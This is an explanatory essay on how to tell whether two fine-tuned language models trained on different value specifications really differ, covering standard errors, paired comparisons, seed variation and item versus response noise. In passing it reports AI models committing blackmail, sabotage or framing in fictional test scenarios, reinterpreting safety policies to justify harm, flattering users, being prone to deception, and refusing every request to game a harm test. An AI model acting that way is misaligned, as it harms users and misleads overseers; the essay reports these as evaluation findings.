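# Telling whether two fine-tuned language models really behave differently

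## How two variants come to be compared

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train a model on an enormous body of writing, then train it again on far less material so that it behaves as an assistant. The second round is *fine-tuning*, and the model it starts from is the *base model*. Both companies have also begun to write down how their models should behave, Anthropic in a constitution for Claude and OpenAI in its Model Spec. These are *value specifications*, documents from which a developer derives training data or rewards.

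Developers revise these documents. They add the reasons behind a rule, or split one rule into ten narrower ones, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model and check whether the behaviour has changed. The models fine-tuned before and after the revision are *variants*. Chance affects almost every step between the document and the percentage, so comparing variants takes more than subtracting one percentage from another.

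### From the document to a score

In the 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert distinguishes two uses of a value specification. A constitution, in Anthropic's original sense, was an ingredient of training, and the final behaviour was whatever the process produced. A model spec describes the behaviour that training should produce. Lambert adds that the methods are converging. For measurement, this distinction matters less than the fact that both kinds of document influence a model in training only through material that a person or a model has made from them.

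A model usually writes the training data. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values and rankings of possible responses. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe one such procedure in *Teaching Claude Why*. To produce conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, they split the constitution into sections and generated scenarios to go with them. Claude Sonnet 4 then drafted the user's message and revised it. Next, it wrote a reply under a temporary instruction that encouraged answers in line with the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit that section as closely as possible.

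A model in this role is called a *generator*, and everything it writes is a random draw. If Kutasov and colleagues had repeated the procedure, they would have gotten different dilemmas and replies from the same constitution, so chance plays a part even before training begins.

Other pipelines produce pairs of answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Specalign*, drew ten small specifications of 8 to 13 rules each from OpenAI's Model Spec. For each specification, an attacking model wrote requests meant to make a defending model break a rule. Whenever an attack succeeded, the pipeline added the bad answer to the training set as the one to avoid, paired with a compliant answer that the target model had written when given the rules. This produced only 277 to 720 pairs per specification, so which pairs happened to turn up could matter.

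Next, the training program fine-tunes the model. It takes the examples in small batches and after each batch adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it computes, to make the desired text more probable. The order of the examples is random. Some developers train only *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The adapters' starting values are also random. A single number, the *seed*, determines all these random choices. One complete execution of the procedure is a *training run*, and the resulting set of weights is a *checkpoint*. Everything the developer decides beforehand, from the base model to the value specification, is the *recipe*. Running the same recipe with a different seed produces a different checkpoint, which may behave somewhat differently.

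Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clean comparison of two variants in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two specifications that recommended the same tastes in cheese for different reasons, one because the cheeses were affordable and the other because they were American. They trained copies of one base model on documents discussing one specification or the other, then fine-tuned all the copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copies differed on subjects the conversations did not cover. Those trained on the first specification preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, and those trained on the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. Li and colleagues ran each variant with four seeds, while many comparisons use only one.

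To find out how a checkpoint behaves, the developer gives it a test. Each question or scenario in the test is an *item*. In the harmful-request test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the items are requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Any such test could have included different items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool of questions, and the average score over that pool as the quantity to estimate. A variant can then score well because the sample happened to suit it, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, calls the "luck of the draw".

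The answers are also random, because the checkpoint draws its text from probabilities. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several chatbots scored the same presidential actions twice on the same day. The two scores from the same model differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for the Claude models and Google's Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral's model. Scores from different models mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The exception was a pair of Claude Opus settings, which differed from each other by 0.38, about as much as each differed from itself when run twice. A reader who saw only the 0.38 could easily mistake it for an effect of the setting.

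When there are thousands of answers, a *judge* usually then decides which ones count as bad. A judge is a model or classifier that labels each answer, for example as refusal or compliance. It can be wrong, and if it samples its verdicts, it can give the same answer different labels on different runs. The labels also depend on the judge's instructions. Anthropic deliberately made the grading of its harmful-request test conservative, so it flagged many responses that discouraged drug use because they also contained procedural detail. Scoring each unwanted response as 1 and every other response as 0, then averaging the scores, gives the rate of unwanted responses.

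### Why a few points matter

The rates this process produces are often close. Wang and colleagues tested ten specifications on three base models, comparing each model before and after training, for 30 comparisons in total. The compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose in all 30, but by 0.03 or less in seven of them. Models trained on two specifications that differ only in a revised passage should be even harder to tell apart than a trained model and its base model.

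Developers still have to choose between variants. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules: the bare rules, the rules with explanations of the values behind them, and the rules with many added subrules. Among other things, they measured how often a model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful act. With Qwen2.5 as the base model, the rates were 20% for bare rules, 12% for subrules and 2% for explanations. With Qwen3, they were 6%, 2% and 0%. Li and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce this behavior more than subrules do, though the gap between the two is ten percentage points on Qwen2.5 and only two on Qwen3.

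Kutasov and colleagues faced a similar choice about their own pipeline. They measured how often the trained model misbehaved in fictional scenarios where it could commit blackmail or sabotage, or frame someone for a crime. The full procedure brought the rate to about 1%. Leaving out the final rewriting of replies raised it to 19%, a difference large enough to be clear without a statistical test. Leaving out the improvement of the user's messages raised it to 2%, which they describe as "within error bars". A developer short of time might reasonably drop that step, provided the error bars account for all the relevant sources of variation.

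A finding of no difference needs the same care. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that models trained on documents about well-behaved AI did not have substantially different alignment scores on realistic chat and agent tests from models trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a difference the tests could have detected.

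Companies also consider small gaps when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's system card reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 on the harmful-request test, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. It devotes a paragraph to the 1.67-point difference, which came mostly from questions about illegal substances. These are successive products, not variants of one recipe, but the same reasoning applies. Poor results can stop a release. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

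A difference of a few percentage points also matters in use, since three points over a million comparable requests amount to 30,000 answers. A developer can adopt a useless revision by mistaking noise for improvement, or ship a worse model by dismissing a real decline as noise or failing to detect it. Lambert recalls that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users absurdly. Neither the company's offline tests nor its trials on live users caught the fault, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

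### The arithmetic of one comparison

Suppose a developer has two value specifications, A and B. It fine-tunes the same base model on each, with one training run per specification, and has each checkpoint answer the same 500 items once. The judge finds unwanted behaviour in 60 of variant A's answers (12%) and 45 of variant B's (9%). The developer wants to know whether B is better.

The place to start is the *standard error*, which expresses how far a measured rate would typically stray from the true one if the developer repeated the test with fresh items of the same kind. For a rate p measured on n independent items, Miller gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For variant A:

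√(0.12 × 0.88 / 500) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points.

The same calculation gives a standard error of 1.28 points for B. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many items.

A *95% interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured value to 1.96 above it. For variant A:

12 ± 1.96 × 1.45, or roughly 9.2% to 14.8%.

If the developer repeated the whole test many times and drew such an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. B's interval runs from 6.5% to 11.5%. It overlaps with A's, and people sometimes stop there and declare a tie. That is a poor test, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is well established. The difference has a standard error of its own. If the errors in the two rates are independent, their squares add:

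√(1.45² + 1.28²) = 1.94 points.

The gap between the variants is therefore 3 points, give or take 3.8, so the interval runs from −0.8 to 6.8 and includes zero. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the *z-score*, 3/1.94, or about 1.55.

A *p-value* turns the z-score into a probability. It is the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two variants had the same true rate:

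p = 2 × (1 − Φ(1.55)) ≈ 0.12,

where Φ(1.55) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below 1.55. (The resemblance to A's rate of 12% is an accident.) By convention researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction. This one falls short. It does not follow that A and B are equally good, nor that the probability of their being equally good is 12%. A p-value starts from the assumption of no difference and so cannot supply the probability that the assumption is true.

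So far the calculation has ignored a useful fact, namely that both variants answered the same items. Some requests tempt almost any model and others tempt none. A *paired comparison* works item by item, so that this shared difficulty cancels. Count +1 for an item on which only A went wrong, −1 for an item on which only B did, and 0 for the rest. The average is still 3 points, but its standard error now depends on how far the failures coincide. If 20 items defeated both variants, then A failed alone on 40 and B alone on 25, which makes 65 items on which they disagreed:

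√((65/500 − 0.03²) / 500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

The z-score rises to about 1.87. If the variants had failed 30 items in common, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the z-score 2.25, past the usual threshold, even though each variant's total failures would be the same. The totals of 60 and 45 alone don't show whether the difference is significant, so a developer who publishes only the two rates leaves out evidence that readers need. Both overlaps are plausible, because they imply correlations of about 0.3 and 0.5 between the variants' item scores, and Anthropic's companion article reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests.

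Whether paired or unpaired, the standard error covers only part of the uncertainty. It accounts for the choice of items and the randomness of single answers, because each of the 500 scores reflects both. But it treats the two checkpoints as given and the judge's labels as correct. Either rate might have been different with another seed, another set of training examples from the generator, another wording of the test prompts or another judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of how fine-tuning on narrow data spreads bad behaviour, acknowledges that the largest of these gaps in its own figures is variation between seeds. Its intervals come from redrawing the test items 300 times, and each fine-tuning configuration has a single seed. The standard error for A and B also leaves out variation between seeds, because the developer trained each variant only once. Using 50,000 items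 instead of 500 would shrink the unpaired standard error from 1.94 points to 0.19 if the two rates stayed the same, but it would still leave out that variation.

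## What a "real difference" can mean

Variant A gave 60 unwanted answers to 500 items and variant B gave 45. A developer who says "B behaves better" could mean any of four things, and the evidence needed to support the claim depends on which one they mean.

### Four claims

The narrowest claim is the *score claim*, that these two checkpoints differ on these 500 items. Apart from wrong labels, only *response noise*, the error from the randomness of sampled answers, can make it wrong. To test the claim, the developer runs the same items several more times and checks whether B stays ahead. Under *greedy decoding*, where a model always takes the most probable next piece of text, repeated answers would barely change, so there would be almost nothing to test. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly notes that, for medical images, a difference between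 two measurements on the same material contains no sampling error. A true score claim covers only these 500 items, which is enough if the developer cares about no others, as with a fixed list of requests that a contract requires the model to refuse.

The *checkpoint claim* is that the two checkpoints differ on items of this kind. If it is true, B's checkpoint should also do better on the next batch of similar requests. Testing this claim also involves *item noise*, the error from using this set of items instead of another equally good one. To estimate it, the developer can write new items or imitate them with a *bootstrap*. In a bootstrap, the developer draws 500 items at random from the existing 500, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies.

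The same answers give these two claims different standard errors. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of tests for code-writing models, gives the variance of a score over N items with R answers to each as

(σ² + μ/R) / N,

where σ² is the variance of the true rates from item to item and μ is the average variance of repeated answers to one item. For the score claim σ² drops out, which leaves μ/(NR). Suppose the two parts contribute equally to variant A's 12%. With one answer per item, the standard error is 1.03 percentage points for the score claim and 1.45 for the checkpoint claim. With ten answers per item, the figures are 0.32 and 1.08. More answers would take the error in the score claim towards zero, but the error in the checkpoint claim would never fall below 1.03.

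The *recipe claim* is that the two recipes differ on average over seeds. To test it, the developer has to train again. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, drew this distinction between a model as an artifact and the procedure that made it. They trained BERT, an early language model, 25 times with different seeds, and defined a procedure's performance as

θ = E[L(S)],

the average, over all seeds S, of the true performance L of the checkpoint that each seed produces. Their *Multi-Bootstrap* redraws seeds and test items together, so that its intervals reflect both. If the recipe claim is true, a developer who trains again should expect a better checkpoint from B's recipe than from A's, though any single run may disappoint.

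The last claim is the *specification claim*, that the recipes differ because of the value specification. Extra seeds cannot establish this, because the recipes may differ in other ways. The generator may have written longer replies for B, or the developer may have updated the generator between the two runs. To test the claim, the developer has to change the specification while holding everything else fixed. It also has to generate fresh training data from each document, because the generator's output is random too. If the claim is true, the developer has a reason to keep the revised specification as well as the checkpoint it produced.

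### From a score to a specification

The inference from "B scored better than A" to "specification B gives better behaviour" needs every step below.

| Step in the argument | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| B's checkpoint gave fewer answers that the judge labelled as unwanted | The two totals |
| The labels are correct, or equally wrong for both variants | Human labels for a sample of each variant's answers |
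| B's checkpoint would do better again on the same items | Repeated answers |
| It would do better on other items of this kind | New or resampled items |
| Other checkpoints from the two recipes would differ the same way on average | Several training runs per recipe |
| Nothing but the specification accounts for the difference between recipes | Control conditions, with fresh data from each document |
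| Fewer unwanted answers on this test amounts to better behaviour | Tests of what else changed, and an argument about values |

The paired z-score of 1.87 in the earlier example applies only to the steps about repeated answers and other items. The final step also needs checking, because a model that refuses every request gives no unwanted answers to harmful ones.

The step about other checkpoints is the easiest to overlook. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe overlooking it in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek, and for weeks they interpreted results of the form "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y" by assuming, without ever checking, that a second run of recipe A would score x again.

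Evidence for one step can also be mistaken for evidence for another. For *SHARD* (2026), a method for making models both safe and helpful, the researchers did not have the resources to retrain every model from several seeds. Instead, they kept a trained adapter fixed and sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts, which tests only whether the result holds when the same model answers again. They state that this does not replace retraining, but a reader who sees "five seeds" in a table might think it means five training runs.

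### Training specification A twice

Suppose the developer trains on specification A a second time, changing only the seed, and mistakenly labels the new checkpoint B. The checkpoint claim may well be true of this pair, since two sets of weights rarely have exactly the same true rate of unwanted answers, but the recipe claim is false because both checkpoints came from the same recipe.

How often would the usual test mislead the developer? Say that the true rates of checkpoints from this recipe have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The true difference between two of them then has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5 = 2.12 points. The paired test on 500 items adds an error of 1.6 points, so measured differences have a standard deviation of

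√(2.12² + 1.6²) = 2.66 points.

A difference counts as significant beyond 1.96 × 1.6 = 3.14 points, and the chance of one that large is

2 × (1 − Φ(3.14/2.66)) ≈ 0.24.

The developer would find a "significant" difference 24% of the time when comparing specification A with itself, although the conventional threshold seems to imply a rate of 5%. With 50,000 items, the test's error would shrink to 0.16 points and the rate would rise to 88%, because a bigger test detects smaller differences between the checkpoints. Those differences are real, but the specification doesn't cause them.

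Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, ran this experiment on small neural networks that label words in sentences, for instance as names of people or places. For each of seven tasks, they trained 100,000 networks with identical code but different random numbers, divided them at random into two "approaches", and compared 50,000 pairs. Depending on the task, between 10.7% and 34.5% of the pairs differed significantly at the 0.05 level. Picking the best of 50 networks from each side on separate data before the comparison lowered the range only to 9.4% to 29.1%. They found that the significance test correctly detected differences between networks, but those differences did not show that one approach was better. The same reasoning can be applied to language models, but the percentages should not be, because these networks were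 tiny by current standards.

A developer who does this deliberately is running a *same-specification control*. The developer compares runs trained on the same value specification to learn how large a difference chance alone produces, then judges the gap between A and B against that difference. Kirouane and Petrocheilos liken this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* puts the minimum at one additional training run. One extra run is too few for an interval, but if two checkpoints trained on specification A differ by four points, a three-point advantage for B is no longer persuasive.

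The control can restart the pipeline at different stages. Retraining on the same examples captures the randomness of training but not the randomness of generating the data. To capture both, the developer has to generate a new dataset from specification A before the second training run. That is the better comparison when the claim is about the specification.

### Which error bar is the right one?

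Researchers disagree about which source of error deserves the most attention, partly because they use "seed" for different things. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on images and video. When they ran one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, three times with different seeds, its scores had a standard deviation below 0.5 points on each of the five tasks they measured. The choice of items created far more uncertainty. On an event-verification task with 163 items, the same model's 95% interval was plus or minus 7.64 points. They conclude that item sampling is the dominant source of uncertainty, that repeated seeds cannot measure it, and that readers should use the item-level intervals to compare models.

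That is sound advice for their benchmark. But they only varied the seed when rerunning a finished model under greedy decoding, not when training it, so the small standard deviation is no evidence that training is consistent.

In the Greek study, by contrast, each new seed meant a new training run. Scores from three runs of one configuration spanned 7.7 points on a 1,000-item test, where the error from item sampling alone was about ±3.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore call training variation the "operative error bar". Their estimate of its size is rough, because three runs are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

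Bhat and colleagues compare finished models, so they need to support the checkpoint claim, and retraining would be irrelevant. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare training corpora and schedules, so they need to support the recipe claim. A developer comparing two value specifications needs an error bar that includes variation from both the training runs and the choice of items, because adding training runs does not remove the variation from the items.

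The larger source of noise does not always deserve the most attention. In the experiments of *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), most of the noise within one protocol came from sampling answers, but more sampling easily removes that noise. The noise from training, a standard deviation of 0.0053 in the score, would remain no matter how many answers the researchers collected.

Differences in test scores between training runs may often not reflect real differences in overall error rate. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined image classifiers trained repeatedly with the same recipe. Their test scores varied, but a run that did well on one part of the test set was no more likely to do well on another. The networks made different mistakes at almost the same overall rate. With full-length training, the estimated standard deviation of the true error rate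 was only 0.033 percentage points. If value training behaved like this, comparing two runs trained on specification A would give a significant result about 5% of the time, as it should, and item-level error bars would also be enough to support the recipe claim.

I would not expect that comfort to extend to fine-tuning on values.

The same study found that shorter training may leave real differences between runs, and fine-tuning is usually short. In the Greek experiment, the lowest-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. All three runs were tested on the same items, so an unlucky set of items does not explain the difference.

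### The case for judging only the checkpoint

A developer might reply that the average over seeds doesn't matter in practice, because users will only interact with the one checkpoint it releases. If B's checkpoint handles harmful requests better, users benefit whether the cause was the revised specification or a lucky seed.

For a release decision, the developer needs only the checkpoint claim, with error bars that account for variation in items, answers and labels. A second training run would add no information about the model it is about to ship. The developer could train ten checkpoints on one specification and release the best, provided it tested that one on new items.

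The reply fails once the developer wants to reuse the result. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) distinguishes checking a model, which settles whether to deploy it, from measuring the failure rate over repeated runs, which settles whether the recipe is worth keeping. A company that adopts a revised constitution will train later models on it, and any benefit that came from a lucky seed will not carry over to them. The same problem applies to researchers who publish a comparison of specifications on a small model that nobody will deploy, because the comparison is useful only for what it shows about the recipes or the documents. Yet in the paper's survey of 300 fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face, only three had documentation that reported results from more than one training run.

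They also point out that an average over seeds can hide what matters. One of their recipes trained a detector of false answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, several of them close to guessing. The mean lay between the two groups, where almost no run scored. They therefore propose a different recipe claim:

Pr[S(h) < τ] ≤ ε,

meaning that a checkpoint h from the recipe scores below a required level τ with probability no greater than ε. Specification B could win on average and still produce an unacceptable checkpoint more often than A. A developer that retrains often, and checks each result only lightly, should care more about the second fact.

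### Four constitutions, one training run each

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much a careful design can establish without repeated training. The researchers wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. The consequentialist one requires the model to judge actions by their results, and the deontological one imposes duties that apply regardless of results. The virtue constitution, based on Aristotle, calls for excellent judgement and character. The subordinate one requires the model to take its goals from humans.

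All the models started from the same copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model that the researchers had fine-tuned to be helpful but not safe. This model answered a set of harmful requests, and a larger model, Hermes 3 405B, criticised the answers and rewrote them to fit one of the four constitutions. The requests were the same for each constitution. Each training set combined 500 rewritten answers with 500 ordinary helpful ones. For each constitution, the researchers trained one model on a broad range of harmful requests, one on harassment only and one on illegal acts only, which made twelve models in all.

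They then gave each model 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, and sampled five answers to each. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. The starting model gave harmful answers 92.1% of the time. The fine-tuned models had these rates, in per cent:

| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
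| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

Del Pinal and colleagues rank the virtue model first among the broadly trained models, the deontological and consequentialist models tied for second, and the subordinate model last. When the models are trained on harassment only, the consequentialist model is significantly safer than the others. Because the ranking can change in this way, they argue that developers should choose a constitution partly by how well its effects carry over to situations unlike the training data.

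In a second test, the models were asked whether they would say each of 360 statements about ethics, and the constitutions clearly affected the answers. The broadly trained consequentialist model agreed with utilitarianism on 82% of the relevant items and with deontology on 13%, while the deontological model agreed on 16% and 63%. The starting model had scored 61% and 63%, so deontological training lowered agreement with utilitarianism without raising agreement with deontology. The virtue model agreed with virtue ethics on 90% of items, compared with 93% for the starting model. The subordinate model's agreement with deference to authority fell from 56.7% to 33.3%, largely because it hedged.

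The appendices describe one adapter per condition and report no repeated training runs. The researchers computed intervals for the HarmBench rates by bootstrapping over requests, which suits the checkpoint claim. But to compare models, they used a chi-square test that treats the 1,200 answers, five to each of 240 requests, as independent. Answers to the same request tend to agree. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* explains that pooling R answers per item understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item.

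In the reversal after harassment-only training, the consequentialist model leads the virtue model by 3.5 points. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.64 points and a z-score of 2.1. If the correlation ρ were 0.5, the variance would triple and the z-score would fall to 1.2. Any correlation above about 0.05 would put the z-score below 1.96. Comparing the models request by request could recover some or all of the lost precision, but the published test does not do that. The scores in the table do show a reversal, but it is doubtful even as a claim about these checkpoints.

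The subordinate model's last place is better supported. Its eight-point gap from the next-worst broadly trained model has a z-score of about 3.5, so it would remain significant after the same correction. The model also comes last in all three columns, which involved separate training. If the constitutions made no difference and the runs were independent, some constitution would come last in every column about 6% of the time. The three columns together therefore give modest support for a recipe claim, more than a single column could.

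The ethical statements offer better support. In all three kinds of training, the consequentialist model agreed more with utilitarianism than the deontological model did, and less with deontology, by margins of 15 to 66 points. Differences between seeds could produce that pattern only if they were very large and happened to match the content of the documents each time. This kind of training also almost certainly reduces harmful answers, since even the worst of the twelve models improved on the starting model by 56 points.

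To test the specification claim, the design holds the starting model, the requests, the rewriting model and the training settings fixed, which removes many rival explanations. But each ethical theory is represented by only one text and one dataset per kind of training. The virtue constitution contains an explicit instruction to refuse harmful requests, while the subordinate one stresses obedience, so their harm rates may reflect those instructions more than the theories behind them. Repeated runs would at least have shown which of the smaller gaps come from the recipes rather than chance, and Del Pinal and colleagues estimate that training the full set of models takes only a few hours on a single graphics processor.

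## Error from the choice of questions and from sampled answers

If we take both checkpoints as given and assume the judge makes no mistakes, only item noise and response noise affect the three-point gap between variants A and B. How much the developer would gain from repeating the test depends on the size of each.

Suppose the developer had run every item thousands of times on both variants and so knew how often each variant misbehaves on it. The table below uses invented numbers and groups the items by those rates. Its last two columns give the average number of items on which only one variant would fail if each variant answered every item once.

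| Kind of item | Number | A's rate | B's rate | Only A fails | Only B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ever misbehaves | 359 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Both always misbehave | 8 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Both waver equally | 75 | 40% | 40% | 18 | 18 |
| Only A wavers | 44 | 50% | 0% | 22 | 0 |
| Only B wavers | 14 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 7 |
| All items | 500 | 12% | 9% | 40 | 25 |

The bottom row matches the opening example, in which A failed alone on 40 items and B alone on 25.

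### The two parts of the variance

On an item where a variant misbehaves at rate pᵢ, the variance of its 0-or-1 score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of this quantity over all items is the response variance. The item variance is the average squared distance between pᵢ and the overall rate p̄. Their sum is

avg (pᵢ − p̄)² + avg pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p̄(1 − p̄),

because the average of pᵢ² appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For variant A:

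0.0476 + 0.0580 = 0.1056 = 0.12 × 0.88.

Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives the 1.45 points calculated earlier. A single run is enough to estimate this total, but not its parts. A variant that always failed on the same 60 items would have the same standard error as one that failed 12% of the time on every item, although the first has no response noise and the second has no item noise.

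### What pairing removes

The variance of the difference between the two variants' scores on an item is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance measures how much more often the variants fail together than they would if their failures were unrelated. Both fail on 20 of the 500 items, a share of 0.04. Unrelated failures would coincide on a share of only 0.12 × 0.09 = 0.0108, so the covariance is 0.0292 and the paired variance is

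0.1056 + 0.0819 − 2 × 0.0292 = 0.1291.

The standard error falls from the unpaired 1.94 points to 1.61.

All of this saving comes from item noise. Once the item is fixed, the random draw behind A's answer has no bearing on the one behind B's, so the covariance can come only from items that tempt both variants. The paired variance therefore has an item part and a response part of its own:

- item part: avg (p_A − p_B)² − (p̄_A − p̄_B)² = 0.0281
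- response part: avg p_A(1 − p_A) + avg p_B(1 − p_B) = 0.1010

Without pairing, the item part would be 0.0865. The response part would be the same.

The item part depends on how differently the two variants respond to the same item, so it shrinks towards zero as they become more alike. Pairing therefore helps most when the models are similar, such as two fine-tuned from one base on slightly different value specifications. For such models, almost all the remaining noise is response noise. Even in the table, where the variants differ noticeably, 36 of the 65 expected disagreements come from the 75 items on which they behave identically.

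Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of pairing in 40 comparisons between open models. The median gain was equivalent to having 2.15 times as many items, and the gain grew roughly as 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. Random sampling limits how high ρ can go. Two copies of variant A would correlate at only 0.0476/0.1056, or 0.45, because only that share of A's variance comes from the items.

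### Measurements on real models

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The method, *all-pairs comparison*, computes the paired variance for every pair of models on the same questions. Where a test had several answers per question, Wang also separated the item part of the variance from the response part. MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had about 1,000 answers per question from each model.

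The total turned out to be predictable. On most tests, for models with similar scores,

Var(A − B) ≈ E[A](1 − E[A]),

where E[A] is model A's average score. The right-hand side is just the variance of A's score alone. Without pairing, the variance for two similar models would be about double. Wang explains the pattern with a simple model in which most questions are either nearly always right or nearly always wrong and only a few lie between. If two models share the same rates on every question, the item part cancels, and in this model the two response variances add up to exactly E[A](1 − E[A]). For variant A the rule predicts a standard error of 1.45 points, reasonably close to the 1.61 in the invented example. A reader can therefore roughly check a published comparison that gives only the scores and the number of items. The rule fails in some cases, such as multiple-choice tests on which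 the models do little better than guessing.

Wang also found that the response part of the paired variance was usually larger than the item part. On MATH500, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from responses. Averaging several answers to each question can then make a test much more sensitive. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two typical models that each solve about half of them:

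| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Neither step achieves much alone. Averaging without pairing leaves the item noise, and pairing without averaging leaves the response noise.

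As a second example, Wang tracked two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix 500 real software faults. One run stayed ahead throughout, but an unpaired analysis could not distinguish its lead from chance. A paired analysis gave a z-score of 1.7. Wang then averaged each question's scores over five consecutive checkpoints from each run, and the z-score rose to 3.5. If the gap had stayed the same and all the noise had come from sampled answers, averaging would have multiplied the z-score by √5, to 3.8, so very little of the noise can have come from the choice of questions. The averaged scores compare two stretches of training rather than two fixed checkpoints, and repeating the training could still change the result.

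All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers. Refusals and value judgements may divide differently between item noise and response noise, so a developer should measure the split on its own test. To estimate the item noise, the developer can average K answers per item, take the variance of the averages across items, and subtract the 1/K of the response variance that remains in them. Skipping the subtraction overstates the item noise. When Wang skipped it on MATH500 with five answers per question, the estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

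### Why more answers are not enough

The earlier formula for repeated answers carries over to the paired gap. With K answers to each of N items, the variance is

(item part + response part / K) / N.

In the invented example, the standard error is 1.61 points with one answer per item and 0.87 with ten, and sampling more answers per item cannot bring it below 0.75. If the gap stayed at 3 points, the z-score would rise from 1.87 with one answer per item to 3.4 with ten, and could never exceed 4.0.

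The remaining 0.75 comes from which 500 items happened to be in the test. Only A wavers on 44 of them, and only B on 14. Another 500 items of the same kind might contain 35 and 20, and repeated answers to the present items cannot reveal this variation. Wang gives an extreme case in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness and score 50 and 52. Asking again would produce the same scores, but the two-point lead could easily reverse on a new set of questions. New items reduce both parts of the variance, so they are more useful than repeated answers when the developer can get them. Five thousand items answered once each would give a standard error of 0.51 points, compared with 0.87 for ten answers to each of 500.

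*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the error variance in a single model's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, to the items. This does not contradict Wang, because the items' shared difficulty cancels only when two models are compared. The design also used eight repeated answers and four prompt wordings per item, which averaged away much of the other noise and so raised the items' share.

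### Items that come in groups

Miller's paper is the usual source for these formulas in language-model testing. The variance split, averaging and paired differences come from general statistics, as does the paper's correction for related items. The correction matters because the formulas above treat every item as an independent draw, and many tests contain related items, such as several questions about one passage or one question translated into ten languages.

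The remedy is a *clustered standard error*. Let dᵢ be the difference between the variants' scores on item i and d̄ the average difference. The developer adds up the deviations dᵢ − d̄ within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups (Σ within group (dᵢ − d̄))² ).

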